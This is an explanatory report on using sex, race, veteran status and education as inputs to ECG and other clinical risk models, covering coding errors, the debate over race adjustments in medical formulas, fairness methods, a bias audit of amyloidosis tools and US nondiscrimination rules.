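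PTB-XL and EchoNext-Mini use opposite codes for sex, so if a hospital sent EchoNext-Mini codes in PTB-XL's format, the model would process every woman as a man and every man as a woman. The software would report no error, and the predicted risks would look plausible. The hospital could detect the mistake by running a separate network that infers sex from the waveform. If that network is 87% accurate, its output should disagree with the recorded sex for about 13% of patients when the codes are correct and about 87% when they are reversed.

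Such errors could affect many people. NewYork-Presbyterian reports that researchers ran EchoNext for eight months on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had a heart ultrasound, and that it classified more than 7,500 of them as high risk.

Even when sex is recorded correctly, the field allows only two values. A transgender woman on hormone treatment must be recorded as 0 or 1, and she may not resemble the patients the model saw with either code during training. Filling in a missing sex with the median is no better, because the median of a column of zeros and ones is the more common value. A clinic could instead run the model with both codes. The choice hardly matters if the predictions are 12% and 14%, but if they are 12% and 35%, the doctor should know that the result depends on the code.

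A model can also fail when every field is correct, because the relationship between demographic group and disease differs between hospitals. At Stanford, 23.3% of Black patients and 18.3% of white patients developed heart failure, so the odds for Black patients were about 1.36 times as high. Among the Boston patients of Otabor and colleagues, structural heart disease was about equally common in the two groups, at 47.9% and 48.3%. These are different outcomes in differently selected patients, but they show how much such a relationship could vary. If a model learned to multiply Black patients' odds by 1.36 and was then used at a hospital with no such difference, it would predict a 25% risk for a Black patient whose real risk was 20%.

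### Changing only the field

Researchers can measure how much a model relies on a demographic input by changing that input for every test patient and keeping everything else the same. They can compare the predictions before and after to find the average change in predicted risk and the share of patients who cross the decision threshold in each direction.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, used this method on language models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care. They wrote several descriptions of each of 120 real cases from MIMIC-IV, identical except for the patient's stated race. The models assigned each description an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

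Each of five models answered 1,440 times for the Black version and 1,440 times for the white version. The levels differed in 6% to 11% of the pairs:

| Model | Pairs with different levels | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

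The direction of the differences is more informative than the percentage of pairs that differed, because Wang and colleagues used a setting that makes the models' answers partly random. Some pairs might have differed even if the two descriptions had been the same, but randomness alone would favour each version about equally often. An ECG network normally gives the same output every time for the same input, so any change after swapping a demographic field must come from that field.

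Comparing average errors between groups would have missed this effect. For cases with a known correct level, the average errors for the Black and white versions differed by at most 0.034 levels in any model. Choosing a more urgent level can reduce the error in some cases and increase it in others, so the average may hardly change.

Wang and colleagues also had five copies of each model discuss a case and reach a joint decision. They tried four communication patterns with each of the five models, and in all 20 combinations the Black version received more urgent care on average. The differences were small, between 0.02 and 0.07 levels. Moving one patient in 20 by one level would produce a difference of 0.05.

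Removing race just before the final decision did not help, because the copies had already used it to choose their own levels, which the last step combined. An instruction to be fair at that step also had little effect, and asking every copy to correct its own bias increased the difference in 17 of the 20 combinations. Leaving race out of the descriptions from the start made the two versions identical, so the difference was zero by design. Accuracy stayed about the same.

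ECG software can have the same weakness if one model's output becomes another model's input. For example, a hospital might enter EchoNext's predicted risk into a second model that ranks patients for appointments. The second model may have no field for sex, but EchoNext used sex to calculate the risk. To test whether sex affects the ranking, the hospital would need to change the patient's sex in EchoNext's input and compare the second model's rankings.

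The study covers only 120 cases from one hospital, and stating a patient's race in a text is different from giving a model a number alongside an ECG, so its results can't be used to predict the size or direction of any effect in ECG models.

Changing the field also has limits as a test of fairness. In the example with incomplete diagnoses, the test would detect a drop in predicted risk from 45% to 30% when a patient's group is changed from A to B. But if the developer had deleted the field and the network inferred the group from the waveform, the test could not be run, even though patients in group B would still receive lower predicted risks. The test can also create unrealistic inputs, such as a woman's waveform paired with a man's code. The training data may have included few similar examples, so the model's output may be unreliable.

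A model's predicted risk can change a lot when the sex code is switched without the model being unfair. If a disease is more common in men than in women with the same ECG pattern, a well-calibrated model should predict a higher risk when the code changes to male. Researchers have to compare the size of the change with the actual difference in disease rates between women and men with similar ECGs. Anyone with access to the data could start doing this for EchoNext-Mini now, because its weights and code are public.

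## Should race, ethnicity or veteran status be model inputs at all?

A demographic field can make a model more accurate without anyone knowing why. Doctors have argued for years about using race in this way, and many medical formulas included it long before anyone trained a neural network on ECGs. Most of the evidence about who gains and who loses comes from those older formulas.

### The case against race

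*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) lists formulas from across medicine that adjust a patient's result by race. One American Heart Association score estimates the risk of death for people in hospital with heart failure. It adds three points for anyone who isn't Black, so a Black patient appears to be at lower risk than an otherwise identical white patient. The association gave no reason for the adjustment. Doctors can use the score to decide who sees a cardiologist, so it could direct care away from Black patients. In a heart surgery calculator, changing a low-risk bypass patient's race from white to Black instead raises the estimated risk of death, from 0.492% to 0.586%, which could discourage an operation.

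Vyas and colleagues object to developers building a statistical difference between racial groups into a formula without knowing its cause. They argue that genes rarely explain such differences, because people vary more within racial groups than between them. They think many of the differences probably reflect the effects of racism, such as chronic stress. A formula that treats these effects as a fixed property of the patient can carry that inequality into future care.

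Classifying patients by race is another problem. The kidney formulas of the time had two options, Black or not, and no guidance for a patient with a white mother and a Black father. EchoNext's race column allows only one value per patient, so it would force the same choice. A wrong entry matters more when race is a model input than when it is used only for auditing, because it changes that patient's result instead of slightly shifting a group average.

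Vyas and colleagues still want researchers to record race and study health differences between groups. Before using race in a formula, they would ask whether the evidence is robust, whether a plausible causal mechanism exists, and whether the adjustment would reduce or worsen inequality. The race adjustment in one kidney stone score lacks robust evidence. The score gives 3 of its 13 points for not being Black, but race did not predict stones when other researchers tested the score on new patients.

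An ECG model could fail in a similar way if it learned from doctors' diagnoses. Zheng and colleagues cite a long-running American study in which doctors had diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 11.3% of white and 6.6% of African American participants after 14 years. Two weeks of ECG monitoring in the same people showed no such gap, which suggests that doctors had missed more cases in African Americans. A model trained on the diagnoses, with race as an input, would learn to predict a lower risk for Black patients.

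### Race in the kidney equations

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Doctors use it to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, where lower means worse. Black Americans have higher creatinine on average, so the equation published in 2009 multiplied their result by 1.159. If a white patient had an eGFR of 18, a Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex had one of 20.9. American patients can join the transplant waiting list once their eGFR falls to about 20, so only the white patient would qualify.

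In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race. Oliver, Nee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence*, applied both equations to 1.5 million adults in the US Military Health System, which covers active and retired service members and their families:

| | Black adults | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
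| Median change in eGFR | −8 | +4 |
| Moderate or severe kidney disease, 2009 equation | 4,147 | 27,596 |
| Moderate or severe kidney disease, 2021 equation | 6,556 | 19,213 |
| eGFR below 20, 2009 equation | 144 | 719 |
| eGFR below 20, 2021 equation | 191 | 515 |

The developers fitted one new equation to all patients instead of just deleting the multiplier, so the results changed for everyone. Black adults gained earlier access to specialists and transplants, while some other adults lost it.

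A new diagnosis helps only if it is correct. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues that the same eGFR now corresponds to different measured kidney function in Black and non-Black people, whereas the difference was small under the 2009 equation. If so, some of the 2,409 Black adults with a new diagnosis have healthier kidneys than their eGFR indicates, and some of the 8,383 non-Black adults who lost a diagnosis are ill. A low eGFR can also rule out certain treatments. In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) cite evidence that the race adjustment had given more Black patients access to metformin, a diabetes drug. They also cite warnings that removing the adjustment could reduce chemotherapy doses and exclude Black kidney donors.

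The clearest gain came from a separate policy. From 5 January 2023, Black candidates could receive credit for waiting time lost under the old equations, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates received a median credit of 1.7 years. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates (95% interval 3.5 to 7.0), and with no significant change among all other candidates (interval 1.8 fewer to 0.7 more).

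Many Black candidates received no credit. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible patients at one hospital got waiting time back, and 104 lacked the old laboratory results needed to prove their claim. People who had rarely seen a doctor would be the least likely to have them. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* notes that transplant centres also applied the policy unevenly.

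Hospitals needed each candidate's recorded race to carry out this policy. Deleting the field altogether would have made the remedy much harder.

### Race in heart-risk equations

The standard 2013 American equations for predicting heart attacks and strokes used race as an input. The American Heart Association has since released the PREVENT equations, which do not use race. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor welcomes new race-neutral guidelines and recalls having to guess or ask a patient's race for the old calculation. Nobody seems to have measured yet which patients gained or lost from the change.

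In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of dropping race from the 2013 equations. For each person in a national health survey, they calculated the risk as if the person belonged to each racial group in turn and took a weighted average. Treating the original equations as accurate, they found that the race-blind risks were too low for Black people, but that 98% of people would get the same advice about taking statins, which lower cholesterol.

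The people whose treatment advice changed when race was included had little to gain or lose from the change. The study's threshold for statins is a risk of 7.5%, where the benefits of treatment equal its drawbacks. If treating someone who would otherwise develop the disease has a benefit of 1, then the drawbacks of treating anyone amount to 0.075. Suppose a patient's true risk is 8.5% but the race-blind estimate is 7%. The patient goes untreated and loses an expected net benefit of 0.085 − 0.075 = 0.010. Across the population, using race gained about 2 units per 10,000 people over the race-blind version, which itself gained 388 over treating nobody.

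The loss from leaving race out is larger when treatment is scarce. If only people with a risk above 12% could have statins, a patient with a true risk of 14% and a race-blind estimate of 11% would go untreated and lose 0.14 − 0.075 = 0.065. In this scenario, using race gained about 80 units per 10,000 Black people. Ultrasound appointments can be scarce too, so including race in an ECG model might help more in a clinic with few appointments than in one that can test everyone above its preferred threshold.

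Using race is also harder to defend when a model helps allocate something scarce. *Predictably unequal* distinguishes predictions that help patients choose their own treatment from those that decide who gets a scarce resource, such as a donor organ. Moving someone down a queue because of race resembles refusing them a loan because of race, unlike using race to judge whether a drug would do them more good than harm.

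These figures may not apply to PREVENT, which Coots and colleagues did not test. Developers who train a race-free model from scratch can add other predictors that supply some of the information race would have provided.

### The argument from more information

Manski and colleagues argue that doctors should use any information that improves a prediction, regardless of why it does. Suppose patients with a particular ECG pattern come equally from two racial groups, and 30% of one group and 10% of the other have a disease. Suppose also that finding a case is worth 1 and an ultrasound costs 0.25. If the model doesn't use race, everyone's predicted risk is 20%, which is too low to justify an ultrasound. If it does, the clinic tests the first group and gains 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 per patient tested. The second group is not tested either way.

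More information can't make the average result worse, because a clinic that knows the groups could still choose to treat them alike. If *r* is the risk in each group and *c* is the cost of a test,

average of max(*r* − *c*, 0) ≥ max(average *r* − *c*, 0).

The two sides disagree only when the extra information would change someone's care. The argument for using race does not depend on race causing the disease or matching any biological grouping, and it would also support using insurance type, education or veteran status.

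The proof requires accurate risks for every group, which are hard to estimate for small groups such as the young Black patients in the study by Kaur and colleagues. Manski and colleagues also assume that the predicted outcome is the illness itself, which is false if doctors record diagnoses less completely in one group. A third assumption is that one patient's care doesn't affect another's, but it does if both need the last ultrasound appointment of the week. The argument is strong where these conditions hold, but a developer has to show that they do.

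Manski and Mullahy told The EduLedger that the need to use race is temporary and would end once there were better measures of what race stands for, such as exposure to pollution. Jones, who wrote the 2020 critique with Vyas and Eisenstein, replied that doctors' use of race encourages people to think that race is real, an objection that applies however accurate the model is.

### When another predictor is less reliable

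Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, argue for including race because a predictor may be less informative for one group. Patients in that group may know less about it, or staff may record it less carefully. A model without race has to give the predictor the same weight for everyone.

Their example is family history of bowel cancer. Among 77,836 adults in the southern United States, 8.4% of white and 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history, and Black participants more often said they didn't know. Yet a slightly higher share of Black participants developed the cancer within ten years (1.5%, compared with 1.3% of white participants).

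Zink and colleagues fitted one model without race and one in which race could change both the overall risk and the weight of family history. The table shows the odds of cancer in each model relative to a white person with no reported family history:

| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| White, no reported history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White, reported history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no reported history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
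| Black, reported history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

Without race, the model gave a reported history the same weight of 1.26 for everyone, which was too low for white participants and too high for Black participants. With race, a reported history raised the odds by 80% for white participants and hardly at all for Black participants. The model also no longer lowered a Black participant's predicted risk when no history was reported.

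Adding race barely changed AUROC, which rose from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants. More importantly, it changed who counted as high risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the riskier half when the model excluded race and 74.4% when it included race. About 72% of the people who developed the cancer were Black, so screening based on the model without race would have included too few Black participants. Adding education, income and insurance did not remove the effect.

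The benefit of including race is clearer than the reason for it. Suppose 12% of Black participants had a family history, it multiplied their risk by 1.8, and half of them didn't report it. The 6% who didn't report it would raise the average risk among the 94% with no reported history by only 5%. A reported history would still multiply the risk by about 1.7, well above the measured 1.02 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.34), so missing reports alone can't explain the result. Some people may have reported a history they didn't have, or family history may have led to screening that prevented cancers. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other effects may contribute.

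For ECG models, this argument applies mainly to inputs from medical records. If a model used past diagnoses of high blood pressure, a missing diagnosis might be weaker evidence of normal blood pressure in patients who rarely see a doctor. Voltages don't depend on what a patient remembers or a clerk writes down, so a model that uses only the waveform needs this correction less.

### Could measured causes replace race in ECG models?

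Sartor and colleagues accept that ECGs differ between racial groups, but they call race a proxy without a mechanism and say it is unknown whether genes, body size, environment or social conditions matter most. They searched for studies of automated detection of abnormal heart rhythms and found 12 that met their criteria, none of which aimed mainly to compare performance by race. They want researchers to record race alongside age, sex, height and weight so that later studies can identify the causes of the differences. Zheng and colleagues favour separate normal ranges by race, but they also call race an imperfect marker and want to separate the factors behind it.

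In sports medicine, race can be a crude guide to interpreting an ECG. Doctors who screen athletes treat one pattern in the recovery phase of the heartbeat as normal in Black athletes. *Beyond Racial Categorization in Sports Cardiology* reports that this pattern occurs in 1.8% of Black athletes in a Brazilian study and 30% of male athletes in a Ghanaian one. Even with this allowance, the current criteria wrongly flag 3.3% of Black athletes and 1.4% of white athletes.

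The review recommends using geographic ancestry instead, but this may not work well either. In the review's own figures, the pattern occurred in about 30% of athletes in Ghana and Nigeria but only 5.3% in a broader West African group. Both countries are in West Africa, so the studies probably also differed in the athletes' age or training, or in how they defined the pattern.

Kidney medicine has come closest to a real replacement. Manski and colleagues cite evidence that race adds nothing to newer equations that use cystatin, another substance in the blood. An ECG developer would need measurements that do the same for the heart, and the public datasets hold few candidates:

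| Possible replacement | Available in | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Height and weight | PTB-XL, with gaps | No race column for comparison |
| Blood pressure | None of the nine datasets | Requires linked clinical records |
| Social conditions | Harvard-Emory, education only | Says little about income, housing or stress |
| Genetic ancestry | None of the nine datasets | Requires DNA |

MIMIC-IV is the best dataset for testing whether clinical measurements can replace race as an input, because its linked clinical records contain race and, for many patients, weight and blood pressure. Researchers could train one model on the ECG, age, sex and these measurements, and a second model with race added. If adding race neither improved calibration within each racial group nor changed which patients the clinic flagged, the measurements could replace race for that disease at that hospital. If race still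 had an effect, that would not prove a genetic cause, because a single blood pressure reading is a poor record of decades of high blood pressure.

Replacing race as a model input may be difficult. Coots told Harvard Kennedy School that her team found it "really hard" to predict diabetes accurately without race, even when they used social conditions, family history and biological measurements. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, nevertheless recommend using social and environmental factors instead of treating race as a stand-in for biology. Their proposal depends on hospitals collecting data that most ECG datasets lack.

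For now, race is easier to justify as an audit variable than as an input to an ECG model. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, a study of emergency patients in MIMIC-IV, reaches a similar view and warns that using race as an input may lead a model to underestimate some groups' chance of admission. Doctors decide whom to admit, so such a model learns how they treated each group as well as how ill the patients were.

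### Why developers accept age and sex

Age and sex are also proxies, age for decades of wear, disease and exposure, and sex for hormones, body size and differences in how doctors treat women and men. The predecessor of the 2009 kidney equation multiplied women's results by 0.742, about as large an adjustment as the one it made for race. The kidney equations without race still use sex.

Age and sex do better on the three questions of Vyas and colleagues. The sex difference in the QT interval is well documented and has a plausible hormonal cause, and doctors already use different limits for women and men for some ECG measurements. Age has a clear definition and means the same thing across countries, unlike "Black" or "Hispanic". *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* argues that some sensitive attributes are too relevant to diagnosis to withhold from a model, but that developers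 should decide case by case, and it describes race as a particularly hard case.

Convenience plays a part too, since developers can usually get both fields without asking a hospital for anything more.

Still, neither field is safe for every task, because incomplete diagnoses can bias a model's predictions for women as well as for racial groups. Developers should therefore test what each field adds for the disease in question and check whether doctors looked for that disease equally carefully in both sexes.

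### Veteran status and education

None of the ECG models described so far uses veteran status as an input, so the arguments for and against using it are mostly theoretical. Veteran status could indicate exposure to smoke, noise, injury or combat stress. It could also be a proxy for age and sex, because American veterans are mostly men and many are old, or for access to care, because some veterans can use a separate health system.

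Veteran status could look useful simply because it is correlated with age. Suppose 40% of older patients and 10% of younger patients at a hospital have heart disease, and military service makes no difference within either age group. If 80% of veterans and 30% of other patients are older, then 34% of veterans and 19% of other patients have heart disease. Veteran status would seem to predict disease strongly, but it would add nothing to a model that already had age.

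Veteran status also means different things in different health systems. Nearly all patients in VA hospitals are veterans, but in a university hospital the field might identify people who also receive care elsewhere and whose diagnoses are missing from the local records. A model that learned a low rate of recorded disease among those veterans would underestimate their risk.

Data from Oliver and colleagues show how strongly military status can reflect selection. Under the 2009 equation, 0.11% of people on active duty had moderate or severe kidney disease, compared with about 4.1% of everyone else in the system. The armed forces screen out applicants with chronic illness, and people on active duty are much younger. A yes-or-no veteran field therefore groups people who have just left the forces, who may be healthier than average, with 75-year-old veterans, who may not be.

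Military status can also affect the quality of other fields. Race was missing for 24% of the adults in that system, and almost none of the adults with missing race were on active duty. By Zink and colleagues' reasoning, a military field could help a model account for how reliable other entries are, but only in a system with the same pattern of gaps.

*Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* describes how the old kidney equations risked delaying treatment for Black veterans. Oliver and colleagues cite a study of VA patients in which the new equation gave 66,190 Black veterans a diagnosis of kidney disease and removed it from 289,242 others. Removing race therefore affected many veterans, but this is not evidence for or against using veteran status as a model input.

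There is a precedent for using education as an input, since the lung-cancer model that Coots and colleagues used includes a person's highest level of schooling. Education can reflect smoking, income, working conditions and the ability to get a doctor's appointment. It also varies with age, because leaving school at 16 was ordinary for someone born in 1935 but is unusual for someone born in 1995. Levels of schooling are also hard to compare between countries.

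Less educated patients may have more heart disease but fewer diagnoses of it. If so, using education as an input could wrongly lower their predicted risk. Harvard-Emory is a good dataset for checking a model's errors by education, but before trusting education as an input, a developer would need data from a setting where doctors order ultrasounds equally readily for all patients.

### Which disagreements could data settle?

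Researchers could find out whether race still improves an ECG model after they add body size and blood pressure, how many patients it would move across the decision threshold, and whether those patients would be better off. They could also measure how often doctors miss a disease in each group by testing a random sample of people. The dispute over the kidney equations is also partly empirical, because laboratories can measure kidney function directly and compare it with the estimates.

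Other disagreements would remain. Manski and colleagues want to maximize each patient's expected health, and they think anyone who would discard a useful predictor must justify doing so. Vyas and colleagues instead ask those who would add race to justify it, and they give weight to inequality between groups. Manski and colleagues describe a person so averse to inequality that they would rather receive the worse treatment along with another patient than be the only one of the two to receive the better treatment, and no experiment can show that this preference is mistaken.

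People can also disagree about whether a benefit is large enough even when they agree on its size. If including race improved an ECG model's results by 2 units per 10,000 patients, as in the statin example, one hospital might reasonably include it, while another might decide the gain did not justify asking every patient for their race and using the answer to rank them.

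## Which safeguards and rules apply to the use of these fields?

A hospital that keeps race out of its ECG model may still need the race field to check whether the model works less well for some racial groups, and possibly to fix it. Developers can fix a model by changing its training data, network or output. The law and reporting standards affect which of these fixes a hospital can use and what the developer should disclose.

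### Keeping a field for audit only

The simplest safeguard is to store race or sex in a separate table from the model's inputs. The developer trains the model on the waveform, saves the predictions, and only then joins them to that table by patient number.

Clinics then don't have to ask patients for their race to run the model. But an audit alone doesn't fix the problems it finds, and the network may still infer race from the waveform.

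### Changing the training

Reweighting makes some patients count more than others when the program adjusts the network. One version chooses the weights so that the disease appears equally common in every group. In the invented clinic from the first section, 40 of 200 men and 25 of 200 women had structural heart disease. If those 65 cases were split equally, each group would have 32.5.

| Patients | Actual number | Number at equal disease rates | Weight |
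|---|---|---|---|
| Men with the disease | 40 | 32.5 | 0.81 |
| Women with the disease | 25 | 32.5 | 1.30 |
| Men without it | 160 | 167.5 | 1.05 |
| Women without it | 175 | 167.5 | 0.96 |

With these weights, sex alone no longer predicts the disease, so the network is less likely to learn this association. But if the disease rates really differ between men and women, the model will tend to overestimate women's risk and underestimate men's. Reweighting is easier to defend if doctors missed cases among the women and the true rates are equal.

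Another version gives each group the same total weight. If one of two groups makes up 5% of the data, each patient and each wrong diagnosis in that group counts 19 times as much as one in the other group.

The evidence from ECG models on balancing training data is mixed. Balancing the racial groups did not close the gap that Kaur and colleagues found at Stanford, and Hsieh and colleagues found that heavily skewed training data had only small effects. But matching patients by age and sex made the Belgian atrial fibrillation model more consistent. Balancing at Stanford meant discarding most of the data. Reweighting avoids this, so it could give different results.

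A developer can also penalise the network for features that reveal the attribute. During training, a second network, called an adversary, tries to predict sex from the first network's features. The first network then minimises

disease error − *λ* × adversary's error,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The first network therefore benefits when the adversary guesses badly. Afterwards, the developer should train a new probe on the finished features, because the adversary may have failed only because it was too weak.

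If the penalty worked perfectly, the features would have the same distribution in women and men, and the model would flag the same share of each group. In the invented clinic, the model would then make at least 15 mistakes among the 400 patients, because there are 15 more diseased men than diseased women. The penalty may also remove signs of disease along with signs of sex.

None of the ECG studies described so far tested such a penalty. *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* instead rewarded its network for predicting age and sex. Its gains may have had other causes, so they are only weak evidence against hiding patients' sex.

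### Changing the output

Recalibration by group corrects the predicted risks after training. For each group, the developer fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, on patients whom the network has not seen:

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × original log-odds.

The calibration slope, *b*, was 0.79 for EchoNext-Mini in Boston among patients aged 80 or over. If *a* were 0, a predicted risk of 90% in that group would become 85%, and a risk of 10% would become about 15%. Patients within the group stay in the same order, so AUROC within the group cannot improve.

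Otabor and colleagues showed that a similar correction can remove large errors, but they applied it by heart condition, not by patient group. Recalibration also reproduces any bias in the recorded diagnoses.

Using a separate threshold for each group changes who gets a follow-up test without changing the predicted risk. This safeguard has the most direct ECG evidence, because separate thresholds raised F1-scores in some of the Stanford groups, but nobody has confirmed those gains in new patients.

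Both methods need the attribute at the bedside, while the training methods need it only in the training data:

| Method | Where the field is needed | Can it change the ranking within a group? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit only | Test data | No |
| Reweighting or balancing | Training and test data | Yes |
| Penalty on revealing features | Training and test data | Yes |
| Recalibration by group | Every patient, at every use | No |
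| Thresholds by group | Every patient, at every use | No |

A clinic will usually know a patient's age and sex, but it needs a rule for race when patients decline to answer or fit several categories. Any default will be wrong for some of these patients.

### Who pays for a lower threshold

Suppose 1,000 people have an ECG and 100 of them have the disease. A clinic could choose between two thresholds:

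| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 88% |
| Diseased people flagged | 60 | 80 |
| Diseased people missed | 40 | 20 |
| Healthy people flagged | 45 | 108 |
| Ultrasounds | 105 | 188 |

The lower threshold finds 20 more cases and requires 83 more ultrasounds, or about four for each additional case.

At the higher threshold, disease goes undetected in 20 more people, who may start treatment too late. At the lower one, 63 more healthy people lose time, worry about their hearts and may have to pay part of the bill. Insurers or the health service pay the rest. If the clinic can't expand its ultrasound service, other patients wait longer, including some whose doctors referred them because of symptoms.

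If the clinic lowers the threshold only for women, the extra detections and the extra false alarms both go to women, which makes the tradeoff easier to justify, although a longer queue would affect everyone. The right threshold also depends on the follow-up test, because one that suits a painless ultrasound might send too many healthy people for an invasive test.

### An audit of amyloidosis models

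Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, evaluated four tools for detecting transthyretin amyloidosis, a form of cardiac amyloidosis. None of the tools reads ECGs, but researchers could evaluate an ECG model in the same way. Two of the tools, EchoNet-LVH and EchoGo Amyloidosis, analyse ultrasound videos. The Mayo score combines age, sex, high blood pressure and ultrasound measurements. The fourth uses diagnosis codes, and the team dropped it from the fairness audit because its AUROC was only 0.49.

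The audit covered 176 patients with the disease and 3,192 others with heart failure, all from one health system in the Chicago area. For each racial or ethnic group, the researchers compared the flagging rate, the predictive value and the miss rate (the share of diseased patients the tool missed) with those for white patients. They gave most weight to the miss rate because Black Americans with this disease are more often diagnosed late or not at all.

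The amyloidosis audit used the "80% rule" to decide whether a difference between groups was too large. The rule comes from American employment guidelines, which say that a hiring rate below 80% of the highest group's rate may indicate discrimination. The results marked as failures in the audit suggest that a group failed if its flagging rate or predictive value was below 80% of the figure for white patients, or if its miss rate was above 120% of theirs.

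These are the results for EchoGo, with some percentages calculated from the published figures:

| | White | Black | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 11% | 32% | 2.91 | Pass |
| Positive predictive value | 29% | 54% | 1.85 | Pass |
| Diseased patients missed | 17% | 12% | 0.68 | Pass |
| Healthy patients flagged | 8% | 18% | about 2.3 | Not tested |

Among patients without amyloidosis, Black patients were more than twice as likely as white patients to get a false alarm. EchoGo flagged about 44 of the 243 Black patients without the disease. At the rate for white patients, it would have flagged about 19. The predictive value doesn't reflect this difference because 20% of the Black patients in the study had the disease, compared with 4% of the white patients. A false alarm can lead to a scan with a radioactive tracer or a heart biopsy.

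Whether a model passes an 80% rule also depends on how researchers express its errors. EchoGo's specificity was 82% for Black patients and 92% for white patients, a ratio of 0.89, which would pass. The same results expressed as false alarm rates are 18% and 8%, a ratio of 0.44, which would fail.

One patient can determine whether a model passes or fails for a small group. Hourmozdi and colleagues withhold counts below ten, but the published percentages imply that only five Hispanic patients had amyloidosis. EchoGo missed one of the five. That 20% miss rate is 1.14 times the rate for white patients, which passes. A second miss would have raised the ratio to 2.3.

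Even the comparison between Black and white patients is uncertain. EchoNet-LVH missed 46% of the Black patients with the disease and 44% of the white ones, a ratio of 1.05, but the rough 95% interval for that ratio, calculated from 59 Black and 103 white cases, runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. The tool also passed despite performing poorly in both groups.

The audit also left out 1,432 of the original 4,800 patients because at least one of the ultrasound tools gave no usable prediction, for example when the images were poor. According to the paper, 42 of these patients had amyloidosis, but the number of confirmed cases fell from 240 to 176, a difference of 64. If EchoGo had missed all 64, its sensitivity would fall from 85% to about 62%. The three ratios do not measure any racial difference in how often the tools fail to give a result.

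Hourmozdi and colleagues, three of whom work for the maker of EchoGo, conclude that the tools carry a low risk of harm from racial bias. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that EchoGo shows no sign of missing more Black patients than white ones.

### The US rule on patient care tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a new rule under this law. Section 92.210 of the rule covers "patient care decision support tools".

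A hospital covered by the rule must not discriminate through such tools. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify those that use race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce each one's risk of discrimination. *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the definition of these tools also includes paper flowcharts for triage.

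EchoNext takes age and sex as inputs, so a covered hospital that uses the model should identify it and consider the risk of discrimination. The rule does not forbid these inputs. The duty to identify tools arguably does not cover a model that uses only the waveform, even if it infers sex from the QRS complex, but the general ban on discrimination still applies to the hospital's use of that model.

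Hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the duties to identify tools and reduce risk. Before that date, the American College of Radiology noted that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and was reorganising, which made its enforcement plans unclear. An executive order in April 2025 also directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that are neutral on paper but affect one group more than others. Many complaints about an ECG model would be of this kind.

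The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* links the rule's section on tools to President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the revocation did not repeal the rule, which was issued under the Affordable Care Act.

A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the rule on 22 October 2025. According to an HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026), the court removed provisions to the extent that they treated discrimination based on gender identity as sex discrimination. HHS therefore probably can't use the rule against a hospital whose ECG model works badly for transgender patients because of their gender identity. The notice doesn't list Section 92.210 among the affected provisions, and it confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

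### US device guidance and race categories

The FDA regulates only some health AI as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. The agency's January 2025 draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* recommends that manufacturers test their devices in relevant patient subgroups. It also includes an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well it works.

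The draft is marked nonbinding and not for implementation. In its list of planned guidance, the FDA has put the final version on the "B-list", which is for lower-priority topics. Manufacturers should check whether the FDA has published the final version, though it too would contain only recommendations.

The most useful part of an ECG device's model card would be the sensitivity and specificity for each group at the device's threshold. AUROC can hide missed cases, as it did in the study of pregnant and postpartum women by Adedinsewo and colleagues.

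Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, issued by the Office of Management and Budget, sets the US government's race and ethnicity categories. The March 2024 revision combined the separate questions on race and ethnicity into a single question with seven categories, and people can choose more than one. It also added "Middle Eastern or North African", a group the older standard counted as White.

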